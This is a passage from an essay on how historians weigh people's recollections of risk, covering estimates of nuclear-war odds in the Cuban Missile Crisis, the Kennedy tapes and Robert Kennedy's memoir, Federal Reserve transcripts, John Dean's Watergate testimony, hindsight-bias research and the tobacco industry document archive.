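|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, as told by Sorensen | One in three to even | The Soviets going "all the way to war" | After the crisis, before November 1963 |
| McNamara | One in 50 | Nuclear war | 1987 |
| Bundy | One in 100 | Nuclear war | 1988 |
| Dillon | About zero | Nuclear war | 1987 |

Every figure in the table dates from after the crisis had ended peacefully. Dillon had argued for an air strike on Cuba. He may have been readier to recommend one because he thought nuclear war impossible, or he may equally have preferred afterwards to remember his recommendation as safe. McNamara raised his estimate of the danger after learning in the 1990s that the Soviets had already delivered nuclear warheads to Cuba, but he kept that later judgement separate from what he had thought in 1962, which is an unusual point in favour of his figure.

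Later estimates by people who know about the warheads are evidence of the danger, but not of what anyone believed at the time. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who advised the Pentagon during the crisis, wrote in 2017 that the risk had been far above one in 100, and on the worst day above the one in ten that he attributes to Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence. Milan reproduces the passage in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Ellsberg based his view on facts that no American knew for thirty or forty years, including that one officer on a Soviet submarine overruled two others to prevent the firing of a nuclear torpedo. Hellman's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war depends on the same discoveries.

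The same people also described their fear, which is easy to mistake for an estimate of the odds. McNamara wrote in 1986 that he had feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night", and a year later he put the odds at one in 50. Sorensen told an audience that "We thought Saturday would be the last day on earth", according to The Daily Princetonian's *JFK speechwriter recalls Cuba crisis* (2006). Someone who believes there is a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war within days has good reason to be terrified, so these recollections fit odds of one in 50 about as well as one in three.

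### The recordings

In the summer of 1962 Kennedy asked Robert Bouck, a Secret Service agent, to hide microphones in the Cabinet Room and the Oval Office and connect them to tape recorders in the White House basement. The president started and stopped the recording himself with a concealed switch. Bouck, a few colleagues and Kennedy's secretary, Evelyn Lincoln, knew about the system. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, probably did too, but the other advisers did not. Kennedy left no explanation of why he wanted recordings. A common guess is that he resented advisers who misrepresented what they had told him before the Bay of Pigs.

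No outsider could check the memoirs that Sorensen and others published in the 1960s against Kennedy's tapes, because the public didn't learn of the tapes until July 1973. That month, an aide revealed during the Watergate hearings that President Nixon had taped his conversations, and the Kennedy Library then admitted that it held tapes as well. Sheldon Stern, the library's historian, began listening to the missile crisis recordings in 1981, but outsiders could not hear most of the ExComm recordings until the library released them in 1996 and 1997. Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive recalled at the library's *50th Anniversary of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) that when he came to copy documents in 1987, he found partial transcripts of two meetings and no tapes that he could listen to.

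On the tapes, Kennedy compares risks without putting numbers on them. On 16 October he said that if the United States did nothing after warning the Soviets not to put missiles in Cuba, "then I think our risks increase" (quoted in Bernstein, *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*). On 22 October he told congressional leaders that invading Cuba would be "one hell of a gamble". According to Stern, in the History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*, Kennedy assumed that the Soviets would answer an American attack on Cuba by moving against West Berlin, that the United States would have to respond, and that each side would then escalate. He was clearly worried about a wider war, but he could have been that worried whether he put the odds at one in ten or one in two.

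Stern writes that the discussion in the meetings was nearly always calm and businesslike, so that a listener can hardly grasp what was at stake. But a calm tone on tape is weak evidence that the participants thought war was unlikely, since experienced officials tend to sound calm whatever they expect.

On the morning of 27 October, Moscow radio broadcast an offer from Khrushchev to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the Americans withdrew theirs from Turkey. Kennedy wanted to accept, against opposition from his advisers that Stern, writing for the History News Network in 2012, called "virtually unanimous". This does not show that Kennedy thought war more likely than they did. He considered the missiles in Turkey obsolete, so he may have thought that he was giving up less. Suppose, with invented values, that he counted a war as a loss of 1,000 and the damage that a trade would do to NATO as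 a loss of 5. The trade would have been worth making if it lowered the chance of war by more than half a percentage point.

### "Thirteen Days" and what Robert Kennedy said in the room

Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, came out in 1969, the year after his assassination. In it he urges caution and backs the blockade against those who want to bomb or invade. Many historians accepted this account, and Stern says he did too until he heard the recording of the first meeting.

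In his 1978 biography of Robert Kennedy, Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in the Kennedy White House, quoted a remark from that meeting that he had found in Robert Kennedy's private papers. Kennedy warned that if the United States bombed the missile sites and airfields, "You are going to kill an awful lot of people". Schlesinger took this as proof that he had been "a dove from the start". But on the tape, as Stern explains in the History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Kennedy is arguing that bombing would be too weak a response and that the United States should invade. The quotation was genuine, but without the surrounding conversation it gave the opposite impression of what he wanted. Stern suspects that Kennedy may have used the tapes selectively to shape his reputation, though he told the 2012 forum that it is still unclear whether anyone deliberately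 misled Schlesinger.

Stern found more conflicts between the memoir and the tapes. In the book, Robert Kennedy writes that he supported McNamara's case for a blockade. On the tapes, after 18 October, he was still pressing for an invasion as "the last chance we will have to destroy Castro". Late in the second week he suggested that destroying the missile base first might be wiser than a clash with Soviet ships. The book also says that other duties often kept Rusk from attending, but he was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. Stern says Rusk was the only participant who openly challenged Kennedy's belligerent proposals.

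The attendance count is the most secure of these findings because it requires no judgement of tone or context. Other corrections are harder to test. The memoir says McNamara had become the strongest advocate of a blockade "by Wednesday". Stern counters that McNamara kept calling for "nothing short of a full invasion" and demanded escalation on the evening of 27 October. But nobody recorded the advisers that Wednesday, 17 October, when they met at the State Department without the president. McNamara could have argued for a blockade that day and for something harsher on other days.

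The tapes also do not prove that Robert Kennedy believed everything he proposed. People in a long meeting may argue for a harsh option to test it, like the sceptics Obama's officials appointed before the bin Laden raid. A private note to his brother makes this less likely, because he had no need to act a part there. On 27 October he wrote to the president that "if we go in we go in hard", and urged him to call up ships the next day. The note was in a file for 16 October, but Stern dated it to the 27th because it refers to a 9 p.m. meeting and to calling up reserves, which the tape shows the advisers discussing at that hour.

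Stern calls Robert Kennedy's memoir "largely fictional" and makes a strong case for this where it covers Kennedy's own part in the debate. Stern says Kennedy drafted the book probably for release before his brother's 1964 re-election campaign. After the assassination, an aide, Kenneth O'Donnell, read a version and remarked that he had thought Robert's brother was president during the crisis. Kennedy is supposed to have replied, "He's not running, and I am." Stern heard this in 2011 from a former member of the White House staff, and another version gives a different reply, so the exchange is weak evidence of Kennedy's motive. However, Kennedy did run for the Senate in 1964, and a reputation for saving the peace would have helped him.

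### The missiles in Turkey

The most serious omission in *Thirteen Days* concerns how the crisis ended. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy met Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and told him that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months. The promise to remove the missiles had to stay secret. Only about half of the president's senior advisers knew of it, Bernstein writes, and they and their successors hid it for about 25 years. Lyndon Johnson, then vice-president, did not know of it even after he became president.

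Sorensen and Schlesinger both left the deal over the missiles in Turkey out of their 1965 books. The public story was that Kennedy had refused to trade, and that his advisers had ignored Khrushchev's demand about Turkey and answered an earlier, milder letter. *Thirteen Days* revealed in 1969 that the missiles had come up, but it denied that there had been an explicit exchange. The diary on which Robert Kennedy based the book did refer to an explicit deal. Sorensen edited the manuscript after Robert Kennedy's death, and he admitted at a Moscow conference in January 1989, with Dobrynin present, that he had cut those references.

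Soon after Sorensen's admission, the Russians released Dobrynin's cable to Moscow about the negotiations, and historians published it. Blanton says it shows Robert Kennedy making the deal explicit while handing back a formal Soviet letter that recorded it. Kennedy told the ambassador that such a document "could cause irreparable harm to my political career in the future". Dobrynin wrote the cable at the time and had no interest in protecting the Kennedys. He did have an interest in showing Moscow that he had won a concession, but the cable agrees with Sorensen's admission, which Sorensen made against his own interest.

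Rusk said in 1987 that Kennedy had also been willing to propose a public trade through the United Nations if the crisis had lasted much longer. If Rusk remembered correctly, Kennedy had a way out that hardly anyone else knew about, so on 27 October he may have thought war less likely than did an adviser who believed the only alternatives were a Soviet retreat or an attack.

This affects how far to trust the one-in-three estimate, because Sorensen is its only source and he was willing to alter a dead man's account to protect the Kennedys' reputation. Omitting a fact is different from inventing a quotation, and he had no obvious need to invent one. But in 1965 he published the high odds while concealing the bargain that had lowered them, so his readers saw a president who had faced an even chance of war without giving way. Kennedy probably did say something like what Sorensen reported. The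 remark is good evidence that soon after the crisis he wanted people close to him to think the danger had been great. It is weaker evidence of the odds he had in mind when he ordered the blockade.

### What the tapes miss

The recordings are more reliable evidence than any memoir, but they leave out some of the most important conversations. On 20 October Kennedy settled on the blockade at a meeting upstairs in the White House residence, where he had no microphones. On 27 October he met with a few advisers in the Oval Office and approved the secret offer to Dobrynin. No recording of that meeting exists, so historians know about it from what those present said later.

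The full group met again at nine that evening, after Robert Kennedy had seen the ambassador. Those who knew about the offer hid it from the others in the room. The tape accurately records what people said, but Rusk, McNamara or Bundy may have sounded tougher than they felt, and a listener who relied on the tape alone would not suspect it.

Most people rely on transcripts of the recordings, and a transcriber has to decide what a mumbled word was and who said it. Stern and the historian Max Holland wrote in 2005 that a transcript is inevitably a new and partly subjective source, even when it claims to be verbatim. Ernest May and Philip Zelikow, two historians then at Harvard, published the first full transcripts as *The Kennedy Tapes* in 1997. In 2000 Stern published two articles on errors he had found in them by going back to the recordings. The notes to the History News Network's *The Cuban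 Missile Crisis, According to Harvard* list four versions of the transcripts published between 1997 and 2002, with corrections that the editors did not mark. Stern is not a neutral judge of his rivals, because he sells books based on his own reading of the tapes. Still, anyone resting an argument on a few words should listen to the recording, or at least check the wording in more than one edition.

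President Kennedy knew the meetings were being recorded, and his brother may have known, but no one else did. The president could have phrased his remarks with later listeners in mind, but nobody can tell from the tapes alone how much he did, because there are no comparable recordings made without his knowledge.

### When the Federal Reserve's members learned of the transcripts

The Federal Reserve accidentally provided the comparison that the Kennedy tapes lack. For years its staff taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to help them write the minutes. Most members believed that the staff then wiped the tapes, but the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to the 1970s. In October 1993, under pressure from Henry Gonzalez, chairman of the House banking committee, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the transcripts existed. The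 Open Market Committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

Researchers can therefore compare what the members said when they expected no word-for-word record to survive with what they said once they knew the public would read it.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used the transcripts to compare meetings that Greenspan chaired before and after the 1993 disclosure. They coded whether each participant, when speaking, agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. This picks up disagreement that formal votes miss, since a member can argue against a proposal and then vote for it. After the disclosure, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan.

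A before-and-after comparison is weak because other things changed in those years too. Greenspan's reputation grew, which might have discouraged dissent even if the transcripts had stayed secret. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, addressed this by comparing newcomers with veterans. Newcomers still had a reputation to make, so the prospect of publication should have affected them more. Subtracting the veterans' change from the newcomers' removes anything that influenced the whole committee equally, such as the state of the economy. The paper used an algorithm that sorts words into topics to measure what each member talked about at meetings between 1987 and 2006.

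They found that newcomers changed in two ways relative to veterans. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests that they prepared harder. In the discussion of what the committee should do, they took less part in the back-and-forth, which suggests that they had become more cautious about exposing themselves. Newcomers also became more influential, as measured by whether later speakers took up the topics they had raised, so the researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from caution.

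That trade-off may be good for a central bank, but it makes private doubts harder for a historian to detect, because once people know that their words will become public, their failure to object is weaker evidence of what they think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of members who doubted a proposal would have said so before 1993 and 30 per cent afterwards, and that members without doubts never voiced any. If a historian starts from a 50 per cent chance that a member had doubts, silence lowers it to 29 per cent before 1993 but only to 41 per cent afterwards.

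The two studies measured a change caused by the expectation of publication. Like the committee's members before 1993, most of Kennedy's advisers had no such expectation, so their silences and objections deserve more weight than those of people who know that a transcript will follow. Kennedy was somewhere in between, since he knew about the tapes but could expect to decide who heard them. In the recorded meetings of 27 October, he argued for a trade that his administration would deny for the rest of his life. That was a strange thing to put on tape if he was trying to impress later listeners, unless he expected them to admire him for it, as many have.

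## How well people remember what they believed

Nobody can check the odds of war that Kennedy and his advisers remembered against a number written down in October 1962, but some of John Dean's memories can be checked against tapes. Dean was President Nixon's legal counsel, and in June 1973 he testified to a Senate committee about the White House's attempts to hide its part in a burglary of the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building a year earlier. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings, some of them with Nixon. He had kept no diary and did not know that hidden recorders had been running in the Oval Office. When Nixon realised he could not keep the tapes from the prosecutors, he published transcripts of some of them in 1974, thinking they might discredit Dean.

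In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser treated Dean's testimony and the transcripts as though they came from a memory experiment. He focused on two meetings, the only ones in the testimony for which he had an apparently unedited transcript.

### Dean's testimony and the transcripts

On 15 September 1972 a grand jury indicted the five burglars and two men with minor White House connections, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy. Dean's task had been to stop the investigation from reaching anyone more senior, so when Nixon called him in that afternoon he expected praise. He told the senators that Nixon immediately asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job and was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean said he replied that others had done harder things and warned that he could not promise the affair would never unravel.

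None of this is in the transcript. Nixon opened by remarking that Dean had had quite a day, and then mostly asked questions. Later in the meeting he complimented Dean for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not remember that. Neisser thinks Dean described the meeting as he wished it had gone. Dean also testified that Nixon had cited J. Edgar Hoover, the former director of the FBI, as his source for a story about bugging in the 1968 campaign. Nixon had raised the bugging, but Dean had mentioned Hoover.

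Dean's supposed warning is the most relevant of these mistakes because it is a claim about risk. He actually told Nixon that on election day, 54 days away, "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". By June 1973 the cover-up had collapsed, and Dean remembered having voiced doubts about it. His forecast covered only the weeks before the election, so he may have kept quiet about longer-term fears while hoping for a compliment. But anyone who had only the testimony would wrongly conclude that he had told the president in September that the cover-up might fail.

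On 21 March 1973 Dean did warn Nixon. The convicted men were demanding money for their silence, and Dean had asked for a private meeting to explain how bad things were. He told Nixon that there was "a cancer within, close to the presidency", and that it was growing. His testimony about the first hour of the meeting matched the transcript well in substance. Neisser thinks this is because the hour was closer to a lecture than a conversation. Dean had prepared it, delivered it as planned and probably gone over it many times since. Even so, his testimony to the senators added a warning he had not given Nixon, that the cancer would kill the president himself if nobody removed it.

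After an hour Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, joined Nixon and Dean for another 45 minutes, a part of the meeting that Dean barely mentioned in his testimony. Nixon said repeatedly, both before and after Haldeman came in, that he could get a million dollars for the men. Dean remembered the remark vividly, down to Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman, but he placed it on 13 March, and the transcript for that day has nothing like it. Dean's date would make Nixon look worse, because it would mean that he was already willing to pay the men over a week before Dean's warning.

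Neisser concluded that Dean misremembered particular conversations but was right about what was going on. Nixon did know about the cover-up. Haldeman and Dean discussed it freely in front of him in September, and he never sounded surprised. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories that seem to be of one occasion but really reflect what many occasions had in common. A witness who says "I told the board in March that we could lose the plant" may likewise be right about a worry that lasted for months but wrong about the meeting, the words and who raised the subject.

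Dean is a single case, and Neisser guessed that Dean's ambition and the importance of the hearings made him reconstruct more than most people would. Dean was also honest enough to tell one senator that he could not recall a particular remark, so his case does not cover witnesses who set out to deceive.

### People who gave odds and then forgot them

Dean never put a number on the danger, but Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, collected numerical predictions before two other events in Nixon's presidency, his 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They asked Israeli students to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, of fifteen possible outcomes of each visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to give the same numbers again or, if they had forgotten one,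 to give the number they would have given at the time. The students then marked which outcomes they thought had occurred.

In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published as a journal article in 1975), Fischhoff and Beyth compared the odds students remembered giving with the odds they had actually given. For outcomes they believed had happened, about three-quarters of students mostly remembered giving higher odds than they had. For outcomes they believed had not happened, only 57 per cent mostly remembered giving lower odds, which is close enough to half that chance could explain it. The bias probably grew with time, since the share of students who mostly remembered higher odds for outcomes they thought had happened was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after several months.

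The lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers give a rough idea of the size of the shift. On these lines, a student who had first given an outcome a 30 per cent chance remembered giving it about 65 per cent if they thought it had happened, and about 26 per cent if not. The rise to 65 probably overstates the effect of knowing the outcome. Most of the events that happened were ones most students had expected, so even without that effect, an unusually low answer would tend to rise when the student was asked again.

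The students also forgot having been surprised. They thought a tenth of the outcomes they had originally rated at 0 per cent had happened, but that hardly any of the outcomes they remembered rating below 30 per cent had.

Later studies found a modest effect on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (*The hindsight bias*, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found that people's judgements with and without knowledge of the outcome differed by 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. If people's estimates of an event have a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations is about 8 points.

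A memory error of eight percentage points would not explain the gap between Dillon's and Kennedy's odds of war in 1962, even if both men had meant the same kind of war. But it can be large relative to a low original estimate. A director who thought a disaster had a 2 per cent chance, and later remembers having thought 10 per cent, has inflated the original estimate fivefold.

Guilbault and colleagues also found that the bias was smaller for real events than for general-knowledge questions, such as the distance between two cities, and smaller for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Memories of real disasters may therefore shift less than average.

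Attempts to repeat another of Fischhoff's early experiments, published in 1975, have had mixed results. He gave people short accounts of historical events, told some of them how the events had ended, and asked for the odds as they would have seemed without that knowledge. A database of replications, in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, tested 890 people and found a difference of 0.60. One failure, a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025) also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The other failure, from 2024, combined a replication with measures of depression, as Seda's study did, so the two may belong to the same project and are more safely counted as one.

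All these replications asked people to imagine not knowing an outcome. A witness has to recall an estimate of their own, which is closer to what the students did in 1972 and closer still to what Philip Tetlock's experts did. Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock could therefore check what the experts said later against a written record. Menand writes in *Everybody's an Expert*, a New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, that the experts routinely misremembered the odds they had given to an event once it had happened. These experts resemble the people historians interview more than students do, because they had professional reputations at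 stake.

### "I said it would happen", "it had to happen", "I knew it would happen"

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), distinguishes three easily confused claims that people make when looking back on a disaster, which it calls memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. Dean's statement that he had warned Nixon in September was memory distortion, because a recording of his earlier words could prove it wrong. If he had said that the cover-up was bound to fail, that would have been a claim of inevitability, which is about the world and doesn't imply anything about what he had expected. "I could see it coming" is a claim of foreseeability, about his own insight.

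Only memory distortion and foreseeability involve claims about what someone privately believed about a risk. A general who writes in his memoirs that war was inevitable is explaining its causes as he now understands them, and he may have been astonished when it broke out. Memory distortion, foreseeability and inevitability can also vary independently in experiments, though Roese and Vohs call the evidence for this sparse.

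Writing a memoir may make the outcome seem more inevitable to its author. Roese and Vohs report that outcomes seem more predictable when the explanation is more coherent, and that a story with a beginning, a middle and an end makes events look connected. Later reading can have a similar effect on memory. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study, describes an experiment published in 2023 in which people's recall of their own estimates shifted even when they had learned only the true values for other items of the same kind. An official who has since read about other accidents may therefore remember having been more worried about his own.

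### After a disaster and after a near miss

Knowing that a disaster happened leads people to remember giving it higher odds than they did, though self-protection can lower the odds they remember. Studies disagree on whether people show more or less hindsight bias after bad outcomes, and Roese and Vohs think much depends on whether the person had been in control. People who were responsible tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew, which makes them look perceptive. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than the opponents who had won.

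Executives in charge of a plant that fails, like those at Fukushima, could say both that the accident was bound to happen and that nobody could have foreseen it. The two claims are hard to reconcile, but each takes away some of the blame. Neither is much use as evidence of what an executive believed before the accident, because one who had been worried would have as much reason to make them as one who had not.

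Dean was partly responsible for the cover-up, yet he claimed to have foreseen that it would fail. He could claim this without blaming himself because he said he had warned a more powerful man. A subordinate's memory of having given a warning therefore needs at least as much checking as a chief executive's denial.

Guilt can also make people remember more fear than they felt. In *Hindsight bias in depression*, people imagined themselves in everyday situations that turned out well or badly. Those with more symptoms of depression remembered having expected worse when things turned out badly, but not when they turned out well. These misfortunes were mild and imaginary, but the finding is a reason to be careful in interpreting the remorse of someone like Bethmann, who spoke of guilt during the war.

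If a disaster does not happen, knowing the outcome should lower the odds people remember having given it. But judging by the 57 per cent in Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment, this effect seems weak, and an estimate that started at 1 or 2 per cent has little room to fall. This weakens the argument that hindsight bias makes Kennedy's high odds more credible, because the bias was probably slight after a crisis that ended peacefully.

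Motives may do more to distort memories of a near miss. People who averted the danger look better if it was great, which also makes a more exciting story, while people who wanted to take the gamble look better if it was small. Experts also adjust their view of how close an event came to happening. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that professional forecasters were readier to accept that history had nearly gone another way when this helped them defend their predictions. He summed up their two defences as "I was not almost wrong" and "I was almost right". *Experts Reluctant to Admit They Were Wrong* reports that when he re-interviewed experts whose forecasts had failed, including forecasts about the Soviet Union, most dismissed the errors and said that they had been almost right.

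| Outcome | Speaker | Pull of knowing the outcome | Pull of self-interest | Likely error in remembered odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Had the power to prevent it | Up | Down | Either way |
| Disaster | Bystander, critic or subordinate who says they warned | Up | Up | Too high |
| Near miss | Favoured taking the risk | Down, weakly | Down | Too low |
| Near miss | Averted it, or had predicted it | Down, weakly | Up | Probably too high |

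Dillon, who had wanted an air strike on Cuba, fits the third row, and both pulls would produce his estimate of "about zero". Sorensen's report of President Kennedy's odds fits the fourth. The table shows only tendencies, and one person can fit two rows. Robert Kennedy, for example, pressed for an invasion and later took credit for restraint.

### What interviewers can do

Warning witnesses about hindsight bias is the easiest precaution, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 experiment, reports that warnings have no discernible effect. Asking people to set aside what they know does no better. Fischhoff's subjects could not do it even when told to, yet thought they had succeeded, according to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*.

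A more promising method is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which doctors learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason each competing diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. An interviewer could ask a general how the Bay of Pigs landing might have succeeded before asking what odds he had given it. Two or three alternatives are enough, because people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was certain.

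Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective. Among the studies Guilbault and colleagues pooled, though, those that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects than the others. The studies differed in many ways, so this comparison does not refute the experiment with the doctors, but an interviewer should expect a modest improvement at best.

Interviewers also use dated documents to jog a witness's memory. Dean had done this for himself, going through his newspaper cuttings article by article and trying to recall what he had been doing at the time. The cuttings gave him a sequence of public events, but he still put the million-dollar remark on the wrong day. Neisser attributes the mistake to Dean's ego. He argues that Dean thought of 21 March as the day of his own report to the president and could not imagine that anything else worth mentioning had happened then, so he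 moved the remark to another meeting. Papers that the witness saw at the time are probably safer than later articles and histories, which were written with knowledge of the outcome. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* says only that helping people to reconstruct their past perspective "might help".

Pressing witnesses for exact words can lead them into errors. Senator Howard Baker repeatedly asked Dean exactly what Nixon had said on 15 September. Dean hedged at first and admitted that he could not recall one of the remarks, but as Baker kept pushing, he agreed that a compliment which does not appear in the transcript was "close to the exact language". He then insisted that he had used the word "contained" to Nixon, which is not in the transcript either. Neisser thinks the questioning may have made Dean seem more credible, even though it exposed his poor word-for-word recall. Dean was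 much more reliable on what Nixon knew and wanted over many months, so an interviewer may learn more by asking what a witness generally thought, and how often the subject came up, than by asking for one sentence from one meeting.

Early interviews are probably better than late ones, judging by the difference between two weeks and several months in Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment. Having once given a number seems to offer little protection by itself, since students who had given odds leaned the same way as those who only worked out afterwards what they would have said. But Roese and Vohs cite evidence that people recall an estimate better if they thought about it carefully when they made it, so it is worth asking whether a witness had to work out or defend a figure at the time. On this count Brigadier General Gray, who wrote the Joint Chiefs' report on the Bay of Pigs plan, is a better witness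 than General Shoup to the odds behind "a fair chance", even though Gray was recalling them sixteen years later.

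## Tobacco companies' internal files and what courts inferred from them

Interviewers can prompt a witness's memory only with documents they can obtain, and companies seldom release theirs willingly. American cigarette manufacturers had to, because smokers and state governments sued them and obtained their files through discovery, the same process that revealed the emails of OpenAI's founders in *Musk v. Altman*. As a result of the tobacco lawsuits, about 20 million documents are online in the largest public archive of its kind. Company scientists, consultants, lawyers and top executives wrote them, as did outside advertising and law firms, according to a World Health Organization manual.

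Historians of the tobacco industry have far more documents to read than historians of the July 1914 crisis, but those documents reflect what opposing lawyers requested and what company lawyers withheld.

### How the archive grew

The first large batch was leaked by Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, who secretly copied thousands of pages of the manufacturer's papers. In May 1994 someone anonymously sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Someone who risks prosecution to copy papers will pick the damaging ones, so the leak was good evidence that such papers existed but poor evidence of what the company's other papers contained.

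Minnesota sued the companies that same year, and its lawyers demanded their files on a much larger scale. The two sides settled in May 1998, before the jury reached a verdict, and 46 states signed a Master Settlement Agreement with the industry that November. Six leading companies had to open millions of pages to the public, as MacKenzie, Collin and Lee explain in *The Tobacco Industry Documents*. All but British American Tobacco (BAT) and Liggett also had to post them on websites until 30 June 2010. Researchers could read Philip Morris's papers from home, while BAT's were in a depository in Guildford, England, so the early research leaned towards the American companies.

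UCSF opened its online collection in 2002 with a gift from a foundation that the settlement had created. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ordered the companies to keep publishing, for another 15 years, documents they produced in American lawsuits over smoking and health, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. She refused the government's broader request that they publish all the "health and safety risk information" in their own files, as the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2009), noted when it reviewed her judgment. Documents that no opponent requested may therefore remain unpublished in company files, and the archive is probably thin on subjects and countries that American lawyers had no reason to ask about.

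The Truth Tobacco Documents Library held 17,893,389 documents on 26 November 2024, according to Glantz (2024), *UCSF adds 151k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco Documents Library*. Of these, 2,880,772 came from Juul Labs, an e-cigarette company that had agreed to disclose its papers when it settled with North Carolina in 2021. By early 2026 the library held 4.9 million Juul documents, according to Glantz's *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*. If nothing else had changed, the total was about 19.9 million, and a quarter of it came from Juul. The number of documents that mention addiction therefore depends partly on which company settled most recently.

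### Papers held back or destroyed

In American courts, attorney-client privilege has an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. In the Minnesota case, the judge applied this exception to about 39,000 documents. A special master, a lawyer appointed to help the court, had sorted the disputed papers into categories and checked samples instead of reading every one. The companies appealed as far as the Supreme Court, which declined to intervene. Thomas Bliley, who chaired the House Commerce Committee, then published the papers online, and UCSF Library's *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents* still lists a collection under his name. It also lists "privilege downgrades" from later cases, which are papers the companies had first withheld as privileged.

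Sampling by category probably let some ordinary legal advice into the archive and kept some incriminating papers out. It was also unclear what counted as legal advice, because the industry's lawyers managed some of its science. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, discussed lawyers' involvement in research projects and "Lawyers' Special Accounts". If a lawyer commissions a study, the company can argue that the result is privileged, so papers on the most sensitive science were among the most likely to be withheld. McDermott, who represented R.J. Reynolds, pointed out that tobacco cases dealt with questions the public and politicians had debated for decades, such as how society should regulate cigarettes. A company in that position would consult lawyers constantly even if it had nothing to hide, so a lawyer's name on a document is by itself weak evidence of fraud.

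Other records no longer exist because Philip Morris kept deleting email more than sixty days old after Kessler ordered the companies to preserve evidence in October 1999. In July 2004 she found that eleven executives "at the highest corporate level" had violated her order and the company's own policies. She fined Philip Morris $250,000 for each of them, $2.75 million in all, and barred them from testifying, according to the Justice Department's *United States v Philip Morris*, an index of the case's files.

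Because Philip Morris had failed to preserve emails, the government also asked Kessler to presume that the company had, among other things, marketed cigarettes to young people and manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted. She refused to draw this "adverse inference", according to K&L Gates' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2004). Historians have reason to be just as cautious. Automatic deletion removes reassuring emails along with worried ones, so it is little evidence of what they contained. An executive's failure to save particular messages is more suspicious, but laziness explains it about as well as guilt. The penalty Kessler did impose also kept eleven senior witnesses from testifying at the trial, where they might otherwise have been asked under oath what they had thought.

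Getting testimony from abroad was slow too. In October 2002 Kessler asked an Australian court to question Nicholas Cannar, who had headed the legal department of BAT's British company from 1985 to 1991. Cannar and two BAT companies opposed the request, lost in October 2003, and lost again on appeal in May 2004. The British company was still trying to appeal to Australia's highest court, with the American trial due to start that September.

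*Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's international lobbying groups, describes its findings as conservative because the companies had a history of destroying documents. This is reasonable because the missing documents could only have added to the groups' known activities. The same reasoning would not apply to an estimate of the share of managers who thought cigarettes deadly, which the missing documents could have raised or lowered.

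### Searching millions of documents

Researchers have been publishing guides to searching the archive since about 2000. The later paper *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants* describes "snowball" searching, in which researchers start with terms from their question, read the results, and then search for the people, projects and organisations mentioned in them. If a search returns many documents, they review the first 50 to 350, sorted by date or by "relevancy", which is the ratio of search terms to pages. Sorting by relevancy will therefore rank a one-page memo that repeats a word above a long report with one careful chapter on the subject.

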